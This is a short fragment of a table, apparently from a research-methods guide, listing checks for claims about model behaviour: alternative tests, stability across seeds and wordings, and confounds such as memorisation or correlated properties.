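| A different test of the same claim | An intervention, if the main test is a probe | New questions in another format | Another type of decision or conflict |
| Stability, with effect sizes | Seeds, settings and paraphrases | Seeds, prompts and sampling settings | Seeds, settings and wordings |
| Explanations not ruled out | A correlated property, such as occupation | Memorised answers or help from the prompt | Unequal cues in the data, or differences other than group membership |
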